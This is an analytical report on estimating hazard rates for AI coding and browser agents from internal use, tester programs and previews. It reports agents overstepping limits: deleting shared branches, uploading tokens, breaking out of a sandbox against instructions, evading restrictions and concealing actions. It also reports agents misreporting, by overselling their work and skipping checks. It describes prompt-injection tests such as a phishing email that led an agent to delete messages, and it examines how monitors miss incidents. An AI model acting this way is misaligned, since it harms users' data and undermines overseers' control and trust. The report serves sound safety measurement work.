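# Estimating how often AI agents meet hazards from internal use, trusted-tester programs and research previews

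## What is a hazard rate for an AI agent, and why estimate one before release?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, operate a browser or send messages. Coding agents work on software, usually with the access rights of the programmer who started them. Computer-use agents operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Most of what these agents do is harmless or easy to undo, but occasionally an agent reaches a point where one of the commands available to it would delete somebody's work, expose a password or take down a service. The agent's hazard rate is the number of such points per unit of use. (In survival statistics, "hazard rate" means the momentary risk of an event among those who have not yet experienced it.) Before general release, a developer has little field evidence for estimating an agent's hazard rate, because only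 its own employees and a small group of outside users have used the agent.

### Situation, action and harm

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of changes to a body of code. It may exist on a programmer's own machine, on a server that the team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

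A situation is hazardous if an action available to the agent could cause serious or irreversible harm, whether or not the agent takes it. Here, the hazard existed as soon as an agent able to delete shared branches received a request that didn't make clear which branches the user meant. If the agent had asked, it would have avoided harm, but the situation would still have been hazardous.

The delete command was the unsafe action, meaning an action that the agent attempts in a hazardous situation and that the user did not authorize or would not have approved. The attempt counts even if a filter stops the command. Harm occurs only if the command runs and the team loses something. If a colleague has a fresh copy of every deleted branch, the team loses only the time it takes to restore them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model) describes a more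 harmful case during staff use, in which the model took aggressive action in a git repository and destroyed a user's existing changes.

Such requests occur in more than one product. OpenAI warns in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that requests like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide commands that lose data or corrupt a repository.

An action can count as unsafe whatever its cause, and Anthropic distinguishes four causes. An agent may exceed what the user authorized because it is overeager to finish the task, make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness. Its log of internal incidents records cases like this, where an agent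 took an unsafe action, but not situations that the agent handled well, so estimating the hazard rate also requires searching ordinary sessions.

### An identity with three factors

The frequency of harm breaks down as follows, with P for probability:

harm per session = hazardous situations per session × P(unsafe action given the situation) × P(harm given the action)

A session is one continuous stretch of work with the agent. To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 sessions contain 20 hazardous situations, that the agent takes an unsafe action in 5% of those situations, and that 40% of unsafe actions do damage. Then we would expect 20 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.4 harms per 1,000 sessions, or one harm in every 2,500 sessions. A product that runs a million sessions a week would produce about 400 harms a week. A trial of 1,000 sessions would most likely produce no harm,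 but it would still provide about 20 hazardous situations to examine.

Another agent might meet only 0.8 hazardous situations per 1,000 sessions but act unsafely in half of them. Its harm rate would be the same 0.4 per 1,000 sessions, but the remedy would differ, because better training could cut its unsafe actions tenfold just by bringing that half down to the other agent's 5%.

The identity is exact if all three ratios come from the same sessions, because the intermediate counts cancel and leave harms per session. It becomes an assumption when the factors come from different places, such as a hazard rate from employees and a chance of an unsafe action from a laboratory test. Each factor is an average over several kinds of situation, and the mix can differ between places. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 20 situations were 16 vague clean-up requests, with an unsafe action in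 2.5% of them, and 4 stray passwords within the agent's reach, with an unsafe action in 15%. Together they give one unsafe action, the same 5% as before. If the agent then moves to users who leave no passwords within reach but make 20 vague requests, the hazard rate stays at 20 per 1,000 sessions and the unsafe actions fall by half. A usable estimate therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of situation. The identity also ignores how bad each harm is and leaves out damage that a user explicitly ordered.

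A close precedent in product safety is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. In the guide, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide treats severity separately and does not multiply the elements together. It also uses "exposure" to mean contact with the hazard, while here the word means the amount an agent is used.

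The hazard rate depends mainly on users and their environment, such as how vaguely people phrase requests, whether the code is shared, and which credentials are left accessible. The chance of an unsafe action depends mainly on the model. The chance that the action does harm depends mainly on safeguards, such as approval prompts, backups and sandboxes (environments that limit what an agent can reach).

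Safeguards alone can change the result a lot. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a classifier built on a second model to screen commands for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers therefore let 910 through and the classifier let through 116, a nearly eightfold difference. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may read more carefully when they have something to lose. The classifier also seems to do somewhat worse on commands that nobody planted. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17%.

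The model also affects which situations arise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post the results of a benchmark run only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a post to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models gave up on that step. The newer model's persistence brought it to a state that its predecessors never reached on the same task, so a hazard rate measured with one model can be too low for a more persistent successor.

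### Exposure

A count of hazardous situations means little unless we know how much the agents were used. This amount of use is called the exposure. A developer can measure it in tool calls (single commands, file edits or web requests), sessions, agent-hours, users, or trajectories (full records of one agent run, with its messages, tool calls and results).

Suppose a session averages 50 tool calls, another invented figure. One situation per 1,000 tool calls is then one per 20 sessions, which is 50 times as frequent as one per 1,000 sessions, though the two rates sound similar.

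Developers cannot always choose the unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, the interface through which customers' software uses the model. The researchers could not reliably link calls into sessions, so they reported results per call and found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is not a hazard rate, because many customers want the email sent. It also can't show what share of sessions included an irreversible action. If sessions averaged 50 calls, there would be an average of 0.4 irreversible actions per session, but that could mean one such action in 40% of sessions or ten in 4% of them. The researchers also note that sampling by call over-represents long workflows.

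The share of sessions with a blocked action is not a reliable hazard rate unless someone checks the blocks, because even a low rate of false alarms per action can affect many sessions. At Gusto, a firm that runs auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. In the earlier test, on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The two figures come from different firms and periods, so they do not establish how many of Gusto's blocks were mistaken.

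The amount of work in a session can also change. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If sessions include more work, the number of hazardous situations per session can rise even if no single step has become more dangerous.

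### The stages of release

Exposure grows in stages, and the users, the logging and the restrictions change along the way.

Internal use, or dogfooding, means that a developer's employees use its own agent for real work before or alongside release. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave staff several successive snapshots of the model, and uptake grew. The company asked for reports of surprising behavior, received hundreds of observations, and ran a monitoring model over about 10% of the actions in Claude Code. This is close logging compared with later stages, but a count pooled over the snapshots combines slightly different models. Access can also be narrow, as when OpenAI kept its long-running model to limited, monitored internal use. It suspended even that use after the failures, and restored limited access once it had a monitor that followed whole trajectories.

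In a trusted-tester program, a developer gives selected outside people or firms early access. A small set of external customers tried earlier versions of Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that they mostly tested capabilities and usability, though they also reported surprising and sometimes unwanted thoroughness and resourcefulness. Such testing can reveal a hazard, but estimating a rate also requires recording how much the customers used the agent and searching the sessions they didn't comment on.

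A research preview is an early release, labeled as such and often with limits on users or functions, meant to gather evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview on the company's Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. The preview was of a permission mode, the setting that determines which actions an agent may take without a person's approval, so release stages can apply to features as well as models.

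General release makes the agent available to all customers of a product or plan. Exposure jumps, but the developer may see a smaller share of it. When Anthropic compared harm under auto mode with harm under manual approval, it used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, but its main analyses leave out employee traffic, temporary chats, Enterprise customers, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sample like that misses much of the traffic in which agents do consequential work.

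### Why the rate matters before launch

Developers test models heavily before release, but those tests mostly inform a different factor of the identity, the chance of bad behavior given the situation. In one test, Anthropic gave models coding problems that have no honest solution. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them, and on 23% when the prompt discouraged cheating. These results don't show how often users set impossible tasks, because the testers built every situation themselves. Williams and colleagues argue that evaluations in general give limited evidence of how often misbehavior will occur in deployment, because testers pick prompts for their difficulty or severity.

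Safety training gives developers a more specific reason to estimate the hazard rate. They show a model dangerous cases far more often than it will meet them in deployment, since a model that saw one in every few thousand practice runs would learn little about handling them. For example, while training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a "user model" that made conflicting edits as the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. An agent trained where such conflicts are common may learn to stop and ask too often in deployment. The developer can correct for this with an importance weight, which is a case's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the training mix. The developer sets the training frequency and so knows it exactly, but has to get the deployment frequency from another source.

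*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that developers may evaluate a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, while the system may meet billions afterwards. A hypothetical situation that arises once in ten million inputs would probably be absent from a test of one million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion. Forecasts of the worst failures tend to be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input.

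For an established product, the natural source of data is the record of an earlier version. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take logged conversations from the previous model and have the new one write the next response. A developer's first coding agent has no such record, and an agent that works for hours can reach states that don't appear in the logs of an earlier agent that attempted less. The alternative is to recruit people to use the agent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who runs an agent on past requests or with beta testers, one session at a time, until the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure drops below a chosen threshold. The basic guarantee requires the test sessions to come from the same distribution as later use. The method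 can correct for a difference if the developer knows what it is, but the developer may not know this before launch, when only employees and invited guests use the agent.

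## What have developers counted in their own use of coding agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on misbehavior by coding agents that their own employees use. These figures mostly count unsafe actions that an employee or a monitoring model detected, not hazardous situations, and some don't include any measure of exposure.

### OpenAI's monitoring alerts

OpenAI has come closest to publishing a rate. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), by March 2026 the company had monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered one at the highest severity. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, went unmonitored.

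Within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, the monitoring model (GPT-5.4 Thinking in the version OpenAI described) reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool results. It looks for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and assigns a category and severity level. Staff then investigate the suspicious cases. The monitor doesn't block actions, so an alert may concern something the agent has already done.

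"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, which gives a ceiling on the alert rate:

1,000 alerts ÷ 20,000,000 trajectories = 5 alerts per 100,000 trajectories

With 50 million trajectories, the rate would be 2 alerts per 100,000. Many of the alerts came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke misbehavior. IT Brief UK doesn't give their share, but if it were half, ordinary use would account for at most 2.5 alerts per 100,000 trajectories. OpenAI counted alerts by conversation but exposure by trajectory, so if some conversations contained several bad trajectories, the number of bad trajectories could exceed 1,000.

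The gap in coverage makes little difference to the average alert rate. The missing 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is 20,000, which would have produced one more alert at the rate found elsewhere. To double the total, they would have had to produce 1,000 alerts, or one in every 20 trajectories. Unusual setups may well be riskier than standard ones, but a thousandfold difference is hard to believe. The missing trajectories could still include a single serious event.

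The zero at the highest severity gives little information about accidental damage. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and more serious kinds of misalignment, such as coherent scheming, in which an agent would plan deceptively toward a goal of its own. An agent that deletes the wrong database while trying to help has a different fault. OpenAI did find agents too willing to work around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal, much the same pattern that Anthropic calls overeagerness.

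The system also changed during the five months. After one agent repeatedly tried to get past an access restriction, OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the behavior, and it revised them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The monitor probably changed too, since the 30-minute delay applies to its "latest version". The average may therefore be higher or lower than the rate at the end of the period.

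Estimating a hazard rate from these alerts also requires knowing how often the agent acts unsafely in hazardous situations. Suppose every alert marked an unsafe action, the monitor missed none, and the agent acts unsafely in 5% of hazardous situations. Five unsafe actions per 100,000 trajectories would then imply 100 hazardous situations, or one in every 1,000 trajectories. If the agent acts unsafely in only 0.5% of hazardous situations, the same alerts would imply one in every 100 trajectories.

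### Anthropic's 52 overeager actions

Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic says its internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and others that tried to restructure a production database (one that a live service depends on). The company attributes all of these incidents to overeagerness.

Some of the logged cases start from a vague request. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Other cases start from an obstacle. One agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials without asking, and another retried a deployment, skipping a safety check that had just failed. Another agent prepared to post a script on an outside service to get help with debugging, although the user might have considered the script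 confidential.

Anthropic assembled 52 real overeager actions from employee sessions to test the classifier that screens commands in auto mode. Each action had either been denied by the employee or flagged afterward. Anthropic says the set is small because, for each case, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

The 52 cases cannot be converted into a rate, because Anthropic did not publish how much agent use they came from. The rate would be about one in 1,900 sessions if they came from 100,000 sessions, but about one in 190,000 if they came from 10 million. Even knowing the amount of use would not be quite enough, because Anthropic describes the set as "curated", and a set that a company assembles to test a classifier may not contain every case that occurred.

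The 10,000 employee tool calls reported in the same results as the 52 actions are a separate sample, which Anthropic used to measure false alarms. Dividing 52 by 10,000 would therefore give a meaningless figure (0.52%). The sample is also too small to measure rare unsafe actions. If the agent attempted one in every 100,000 tool calls, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any.

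The mix of kinds among the 52 cases is also a poor guide to how often each kind occurs in use, because it depends on how the cases came to light. An employee can deny an action only if the agent asks for approval, and will do so only after reading the request. People are more likely to flag an action later if it visibly broke something. Colleagues notice when a shared branch disappears, but they may never notice that an agent posted a script on an outside service.

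### Staff use in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards describe what staff saw while using unreleased versions of its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives some numbers but no rate. Anthropic collected hundreds of staff observations of anything concerning or surprising. It asked for reports at several points, so the total depends partly on how often it asked. Anthropic also monitored about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, using a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5. It reported that the monitor surfaced "occasional incidents" such as aggressive attempts to acquire login tokens and the use of overly broad permissions. It did not publish the number of actions in the sample or the number of confirmed incidents, both of which are needed to calculate a rate.

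When Anthropic described the incident log, it referred readers to two parts of this card, one of which concerns staff use. The other reports an evaluation in which researchers edited computer-use tasks to make them impossible to complete as requested. In one task, the user asked the model to forward an email that did not exist, and the model sometimes wrote and sent the email itself. Opus 4.6 often used such workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them. Because the researchers created these situations, the result doesn't belong in a count of ordinary use.

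The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released only to a limited group, reports "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop an evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it publicly posted a code-related file against the user's intent.

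Anthropic also gives the following ceilings on how often particular behaviors occurred in Mythos Preview or its earlier versions:

| Behavior | Published ceiling | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around a restriction for the sake of the user's goal | under 0.01% of completions | fewer than 100 |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user likely intended | under 0.01% of completions | fewer than 100 |
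| Clearly dishonest behavior | under 0.0002% of completions | fewer than 2 |
| Unauthorized data transfer | under 0.0002% of completions | fewer than 2 |
| Taking an action that the model seemed to recognize as disallowed, then trying to conceal it | under 0.001% of interactions | fewer than 10 |
| Clear cover-ups that offline monitoring found | below one in a million Claude Code transcripts | fewer than 1 |

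How common these events appear depends on the unit. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent usually needs many to finish a task. If a session took 50 completions (an invented figure), a ceiling of 0.01% of completions would allow such an event in up to 0.5% of sessions, or one in 200. The last two rows concern much the same behavior, but the second-to-last uses interactions as its unit and the last uses transcripts. Anthropic published no totals for completions, interactions or transcripts, so a reader can't convert one unit into another or check the ceilings against the few dozen incidents. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of deployment, such as those where the possibility of concealment is more obvious.

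Incidents from behavioral tests and from training, which the same card also reports, must be excluded from a count of ordinary use. One of the serious examples comes from a test in which a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. This is a true rate, but it covers tasks that Anthropic chose for training the model. It would predict the rate in staff use only if staff work presented the same obstacles equally often.

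Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group for 24 hours and ran about a dozen quick assessments before letting staff use it in tools such as Claude Code. None of the assessments caught the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because its automated auditor could not easily imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviors were so rare that finding them required many transcripts, and limiting access to a few people had limited the variety of settings.

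Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model attempted to get past a network restriction in under 0.01% of monitored completions. The attempts took place during evaluations, but the monitored completions also included ordinary staff work, so the figure could understate the rate in evaluations and overstate it in ordinary work. If evaluations made up a tenth of the completions (again an invented share), the model could have made attempts in up to 0.1% of evaluation completions and in none from ordinary work.

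Anthropic found the worst examples from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Mythos Preview, but says this may be partly because Opus 4.8 was used less internally before release. The worst event in a large sample tends to be worse than the worst event in a small one, even if the two models are equally safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again gives a ceiling of 0.01% of monitored completions. The ceiling covers attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic describes the rate as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. But the repeated ceiling can't show whether the behavior has become rarer from one model to the next, because a model with 90 such events per million completions and a model with two would both fall under it.

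### Recall and false alarms

All of these counts depend on a detector, which may be a monitoring model or an employee who takes the trouble to report something. The detector's recall is the share of real events that it catches. A false alarm is a harmless event that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate that a developer observes:

observed rate = true rate × recall + false alarms per unit of exposure

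When an event is rare, false alarms can make up almost everything a detector flags, even if the false-alarm rate is low enough to matter little for common events. Suppose that an agent attempts a certain kind of unsafe action once in every 100,000 tool calls, and that a developer screens a million calls. Suppose also that the detector performs as Anthropic's classifier did in its tests, catching 83% of overeager actions and wrongly flagging 0.4% of harmless calls. It would catch about 8 of the 10 real events and also flag about 4,000 harmless calls. The observed rate would be about 401 flags per 100,000 calls, roughly 400 times the true rate, and only about one flag in 480 would be genuine.

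The developer can't correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, because nobody knows the false-alarm rate precisely enough. A rate of 0.41% instead of 0.40% would add 100 flags, ten times the number of real events. The developer also couldn't detect a change in the agent from the number of flags. If the agent's unsafe actions doubled from 10 to 20, the total would rise from about 4,008 to about 4,017, which is well within random variation.

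A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more unsafe actions. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the employees' harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Whether an action is unsafe depends on what the user authorized, which is often the hardest part to judge from a transcript.

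If people review every flag, they can remove most of the false alarms, and the rate can then be estimated as:

true rate ≈ confirmed events per unit of exposure ÷ recall

In the example, reviewers would have to read about 4,000 flagged calls to find 8 real events. The estimated total would still depend on recall. Eight confirmed events mean about 10 in total if recall is 83%, but 80 if it is 10%.

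OpenAI's monitor cannot have had a high false-alarm rate at the moderate level, because true and false alerts together came to at most 5 per 100,000 trajectories. Its recall is much less certain. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and found other incidents that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish high recall.

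There is a standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping lists. Ecologists call it capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Applied here, it would be:

estimated total = employee reports × monitor detections ÷ cases on both lists

If the monitor caught every case that employees reported, the number of cases on both lists equals the number of employee reports. The estimated total then equals the monitor's count, and its recall appears to be 100%. But the method assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch the cases employees notice than the ones they miss. In practice, employees and the monitor are both likely to catch conspicuous cases, such as an agent that breaks something or openly argues with an error message.

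Checking a monitor against employee reports can greatly overstate its recall. Suppose there are 1,000 real incidents, 100 conspicuous and 900 subtle. The monitor catches all the conspicuous incidents and a tenth of the subtle ones, 190 in all. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor has then caught every incident that employees reported and 170 more, yet its recall is only 19%. The 170 additional incidents show only that employees missed some. The number of reports also matters. A monitor that catches half of all incidents would have about a 3% chance of catching five out of five reported incidents, but almost no chance of catching 50 out of 50.

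Reading a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag would be the most direct check on recall, but unsafe actions are too rare for this to be practical. In the earlier example, the detector missed about 1.7 unsafe actions per million tool calls. Someone who read 10,000 unflagged calls would have less than a 2% chance of finding one.

To estimate how many incidents a monitor misses, developers plant some and count how many it catches. OpenAI ran a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and its latest monitor performed perfectly, though the company cautions that the test is easier than real use in several respects. It also says it can't yet confidently measure how many real incidents the monitor misses without more targeted tests. Many of its 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests, which could help with that estimate if OpenAI also published how many such tests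 set off no alert. Even then, planted incidents would only show how well the monitor catches the kinds of misbehavior that somebody thought to plant.

Anthropic's 83% has a related weakness. An employee or a later check had already detected each of the 52 actions, and the classifier's recall could be lower on actions that went undetected.

OpenAI's count is still useful even though the monitor's recall is uncertain. If all 1,000 alerts were genuine and the monitor's recall were 19%, the true rate would be at most about 26 per 100,000 trajectories. At a recall of 5%, it would be 100 per 100,000. Misbehavior that OpenAI grades as moderate was therefore rare per trajectory in its own use, unless the monitor misses the great majority of cases.

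### A study of 8,600 sessions that found about 2%

In 2026, researchers outside the two companies examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found much higher rates. The transcripts came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the researchers' own organization's internal use of coding agents. The researchers looked for overselling, in which an agent describes its work to the user as materially better than the evidence in the transcript supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

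A case was severe if its consequences were serious or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions broke and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved them in a planning document as the user's decisions. If an agent merged its own code into a team's main version without the required review, that would count as severe monitor evasion. Skipping an automatic check on a side branch would usually count as evasion, but not severe evasion, because a person would still review the work before the team used it.

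Claude Opus 5 graded each transcript against a written rubric. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, checked severe cases by hand and revised the wording. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. These steps reduce false alarms, but they don't measure how many real cases the grader missed, and the researchers note that lies by omission are particularly hard to catch. The true rates under these definitions could therefore be higher than the published ones.

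The 1.9% figure and the ceiling derived from OpenAI's alerts measure different things, although the first is 380 times the second (1,900 versus 5 per 100,000). The researchers searched every transcript for two specific behaviors. OpenAI's monitor covers a broad range of misbehavior, and the 1,000 alerts include only those it graded as moderate on OpenAI's own scale. If an agent exaggerates the state of its work, that may well matter to the person relying on it, but it would not necessarily set off a moderate alert in a system that checks for violations of intent and security rules.

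The rules for judging an action also differ. The study counted a skipped check as evasion unless the user had specifically permitted it, even if the agent told the user or ran the check later. The researchers acknowledge that some users seemed to accept the shortcut afterwards, so some of the counted actions may not have been unsafe.

The counts also use different units. A session can include many requests, while a trajectory can be anything from a brief edit to the hour that OpenAI's long-running model spent on a single obstacle. OpenAI's tens of millions of trajectories may include many short automated runs, each with little opportunity for trouble. The difference in units could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since a typical session would have to contain hundreds of trajectories to account for a factor of 380.

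With Anthropic's ceilings, by contrast, the difference in units alone could explain the gap. If a long session took 200 completions, a ceiling of 0.01% of completions would allow an event in up to 2% of sessions. A rate of 1.9% of sessions and a rate under 0.01% of completions could therefore describe the same agent. Anthropic's true rate could also be much lower than 2% of sessions, because a ceiling gives only an upper limit.

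Users also differ. In this study, one user's sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion, and without those cases the rate would fall to about 1% of all sessions. That user may have had so many cases because they had given the agent explicit rules about code review. The agent broke several of these rules, and the same actions would not have been violations for a user who had set no such rules.

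Many of the other sessions had no review or monitoring for an agent to evade. If only a third of all sessions had such checks, the 1.9% rate across all sessions would be 5.7% among those where evasion was possible. A company whose employees all work under review rules could then see three times the study's rate with the same agent.

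## What have research previews and trusted-tester programs measured?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a browser agent to a limited group of outside users before offering it more widely. These agents read pages, emails and documents written by strangers, some of whom may want to misuse them, so such programs could show how often real users' agents run into dangerous content. However, none of the three companies appears to have published a count of hazardous situations among its early users. The safety figures they published come from tests they built themselves.

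### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025, Anthropic began a research preview of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model Claude see the page open in a user's browser, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* invited subscribers to the company's Max plan to join a waitlist for 1,000 places. Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, so the group differed from later users by design.

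Anthropic also blocked Claude from some high-risk categories of website, such as financial services, adult content and pirated content. By default, Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users could opt into an experimental autonomous mode, which kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. They could also withdraw Claude's access to any site, and Anthropic advised them to start with sites they trusted and avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information.

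The pilot focused mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With new safeguards, it identified the message as likely phishing and did not delete the emails.

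Anthropic ran 123 such test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including form fields invisible to people and instructions in a tab's title, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic published these results when it announced the pilot, so they can't include data from the 1,000 users. It ran all the tests in autonomous mode, which was not the default.

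The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That is a reasonable judgment for someone an attacker has targeted. For users in general, the danger also depends on how often their agents encounter attacks.

### Encounter rate and success rate

For prompt injection, the identity from the start of this report reduces to two factors:

harm rate = encounter rate × success rate

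The encounter rate is the number of attacks the agent reads per session. It is the hazard rate for this one kind of situation. The success rate is the share of those attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, so it combines the chance that the agent acts unsafely with the chance that the action does harm.

If 11.2% of attacks succeed and one session in 1,000 contains an attack, about one session in 8,900 ends in harm. If only one session in a million contains an attack, about one in 8.9 million ends in harm. The new safeguards roughly halved the success rate, but nobody has measured how often sessions contain attacks, so the harm rate in this example could still vary a thousandfold.

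The tests can't measure the encounter rate either, because the testers put an attack in every case. Anthropic said it needed the pilot because internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice, all of which affect the encounter rate. But Anthropic said it would use the pilot to find unsafe behavior and new attack patterns so that it could improve its models and classifiers, and it didn't need to measure the encounter rate to do that.

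Anthropic may well have had the data to estimate how often its model encountered prompt injections. By November 2025, it was scanning all untrusted content that entered the model's context (the text and images it works from) and flagging possible injections. If reviewers confirmed the flags, the company could estimate the rate after correcting for attacks the scan missed. Even then, a pilot of 1,000 people might have encountered no attacks, which would have given only an upper limit on the rate.

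### From the pilot to general release

Anthropic extended the product to all Max subscribers in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), it opened the beta to all paid plans in December. General release followed on August 26, 2026. The company again supported the November expansion and the general release with attack tests:

| Published | Attacks used | Agent | Success rate |
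|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker that adapts its techniques | Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks by professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 with its November 2025 safeguards | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards | 3.8% |
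| August 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |

Anthropic warned in November that even a 1% success rate would represent meaningful risk. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some environments are harder to attack than others, but persistence clearly helps, so a low success rate per attack is limited reassurance for someone who receives many attacks.

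The results for Opus 4.5 show how much an attack success rate depends on the attacks used. The model's rate was 1.4% in November, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports 16.7% against newer attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method. But when Anthropic reran its older evaluation with the newer settings, the rate for Opus 4.5 with safeguards was 0%, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026). The harder attacks therefore seem to explain most of the increase.

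The zero for Opus 5 calls for similar caution. @IT reports that the current test makes ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, using attacks that the testers wrote against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Someone who practiced against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against one newer model, Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged to be of low severity.

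Even in these tests, the encounter rate depended partly on the model. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model saw, because an agent sometimes takes a route that never reaches the malicious text. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models did, but a larger share of the attacks it encountered succeeded. A rate measured on one model might therefore be too low for its successor, as with OpenAI's long-running model.

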